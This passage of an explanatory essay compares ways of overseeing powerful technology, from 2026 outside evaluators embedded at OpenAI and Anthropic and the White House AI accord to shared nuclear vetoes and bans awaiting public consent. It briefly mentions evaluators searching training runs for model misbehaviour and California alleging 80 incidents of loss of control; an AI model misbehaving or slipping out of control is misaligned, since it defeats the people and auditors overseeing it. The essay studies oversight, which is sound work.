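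| OpenAI | METR | Looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of training by trial and reward | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks reviewing the company's tests of model behaviour | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Monitoring training and analysing what happens inside models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

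CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers published, so Anthropic seems to have accepted less control than it wanted.

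OpenAI has given its evaluators less access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about managers might therefore say nothing. OpenAI answered that no standards exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

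Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work essential. The right is valuable because it lets the public learn that a company is withholding information without learning the information itself. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions under which Transluce's staff will work.

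Evaluators also need enough time. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators made this admission in their own report.

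In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no AI company that had said who outside the company could stop anything it did. The rights reported since then also only let outside evaluators inspect and publish what they find, and the companies choose those evaluators.

Six companies made a broader but vaguer promise on 29 September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board to review the audits and make sure problems are fixed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

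Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, the same deadline as for minimum internal standards. None of these deadlines had arrived in early December, though OpenAI says its four evaluators support its commitments under the accord. An auditor may also be reluctant to offend the company that pays it. Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts, and both firms collapsed.

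Public officials can compel companies to provide evidence. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has opened an investigation, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony from executives. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegations are unproven, and courts are slow. But California's voters, rather than OpenAI, choose the attorney general and can replace him.

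### Vetoes shared between governments

Governments have sometimes held vetoes over one another's weapons. In the early 1960s, Britain and the United States shared control of 60 Thor nuclear missiles in England. A British officer used one key to start the launch and an American officer used another to arm the warhead, so neither government could use the missiles alone. The arrangement was quick enough for war, but it depended on a close alliance.

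Rivals can share less, but they can inspect each other. The atomic authority that Americans proposed in 1946 failed partly because there was no group that both sides trusted. Under a 1987 treaty that required less trust, the United States and the Soviet Union each posted inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

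Joint control of AI would be harder to check than joint control of missiles. Inspectors can count missiles leaving a factory, but a thief can carry a model's weights out on a small drive. Governments could more easily share a veto over large training runs, because these need buildings full of chips. Each government could recall its own inspectors, so nobody would have to trust a single international staff. But citizens of countries outside the agreement would have no say.

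### Waiting for public consent

The arrangements above assume that somebody will build the technology. People who signed the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence would rather wait until the public and scientists are satisfied.

In July 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments in recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. A board of residents, most of whom were not scientists, studied the question for several months and advised letting the work resume with stricter safeguards than the federal government required. The council agreed in early 1977. The pause did little lasting harm to research in the city, which later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. But the council had to oversee only a few university laboratories, and it had no power over experiments elsewhere.

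A worldwide ban on superintelligence would need inspectors. They could look for large data centres, and governments could trace the most advanced chips, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print them. But any limit on computing power would have to keep falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, building a forbidden model would take about 1/180 as much computing power after five years. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites, and a long ban might need something close to Bostrom's policing.

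A ban with weak inspections mostly restrains those who are willing to obey it. The United States had already given up its biological weapons programme when the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union then secretly built up a huge programme.

Waiting is the easiest choice to correct, since people can build the technology later. It still harms people if the technology would have cured their diseases. Somebody must also decide when the public has consented. A country could hold a referendum, but the danger would reach people who had no vote in it. The officials who worded the question and certified scientific agreement would have a good deal of power, but they could use it only to keep the ban in place, and legislatures could replace them.

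### The few people each arrangement still needs

| Arrangement | Time needed to act | Small group it depends on | What makes that group removable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader | Minutes | The president and the officers who pass on the order | Elections and impeachment, though neither can recall a missile |
| Citizens' panel | Months | Organisers and expert witnesses | Each panel can have new ones |
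| Dispersed control | Seconds, if it works | Programmers who write the monitoring rules | Users can read the code and switch to another version |
| Company supervisor | Hours or days | The supervisor's team | Fixed terms and an independent body |
| Evaluators and auditors of 2026 | Weeks or months | Their staff | The companies can decline to renew the agreements |
| Vetoes shared between governments | Minutes with two keys, longer with inspections | Key holders and inspectors | Each government can recall its own |
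| Ban until consent | None while the ban holds | Inspectors and those who certify consent | The governments that agreed to the ban |

Being able to remove a group helps only if the right people have that power. The companies can end the work of an evaluator that is checking them, which makes the evaluator less useful.

Practical tests could show which arrangement suits a particular technology. Governments could hire teams to hide large training runs from inspectors. If the inspectors usually found them, a ban would look much more workable. Two citizens' panels could study the same question under different organisers, and opposite answers would suggest that a panel's conclusions depend too much on its organisers or on chance. Companies could offer a large reward to anyone who broke into a system with secure foundations. If skilled attackers kept failing, the case for dispersed control would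 be stronger.

Nuclear drills could include false alarms and compare a president acting alone with one who needs another person's consent. Observers would count both mistaken launches and failures to respond to a real attack. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative measure of AI supervisors is how many decisions a company changed after a challenge, because a low number of stops could mean either that earlier checks worked or that nobody dared to object. Apollo plans to publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, and outsiders could compare them with what OpenAI does next.
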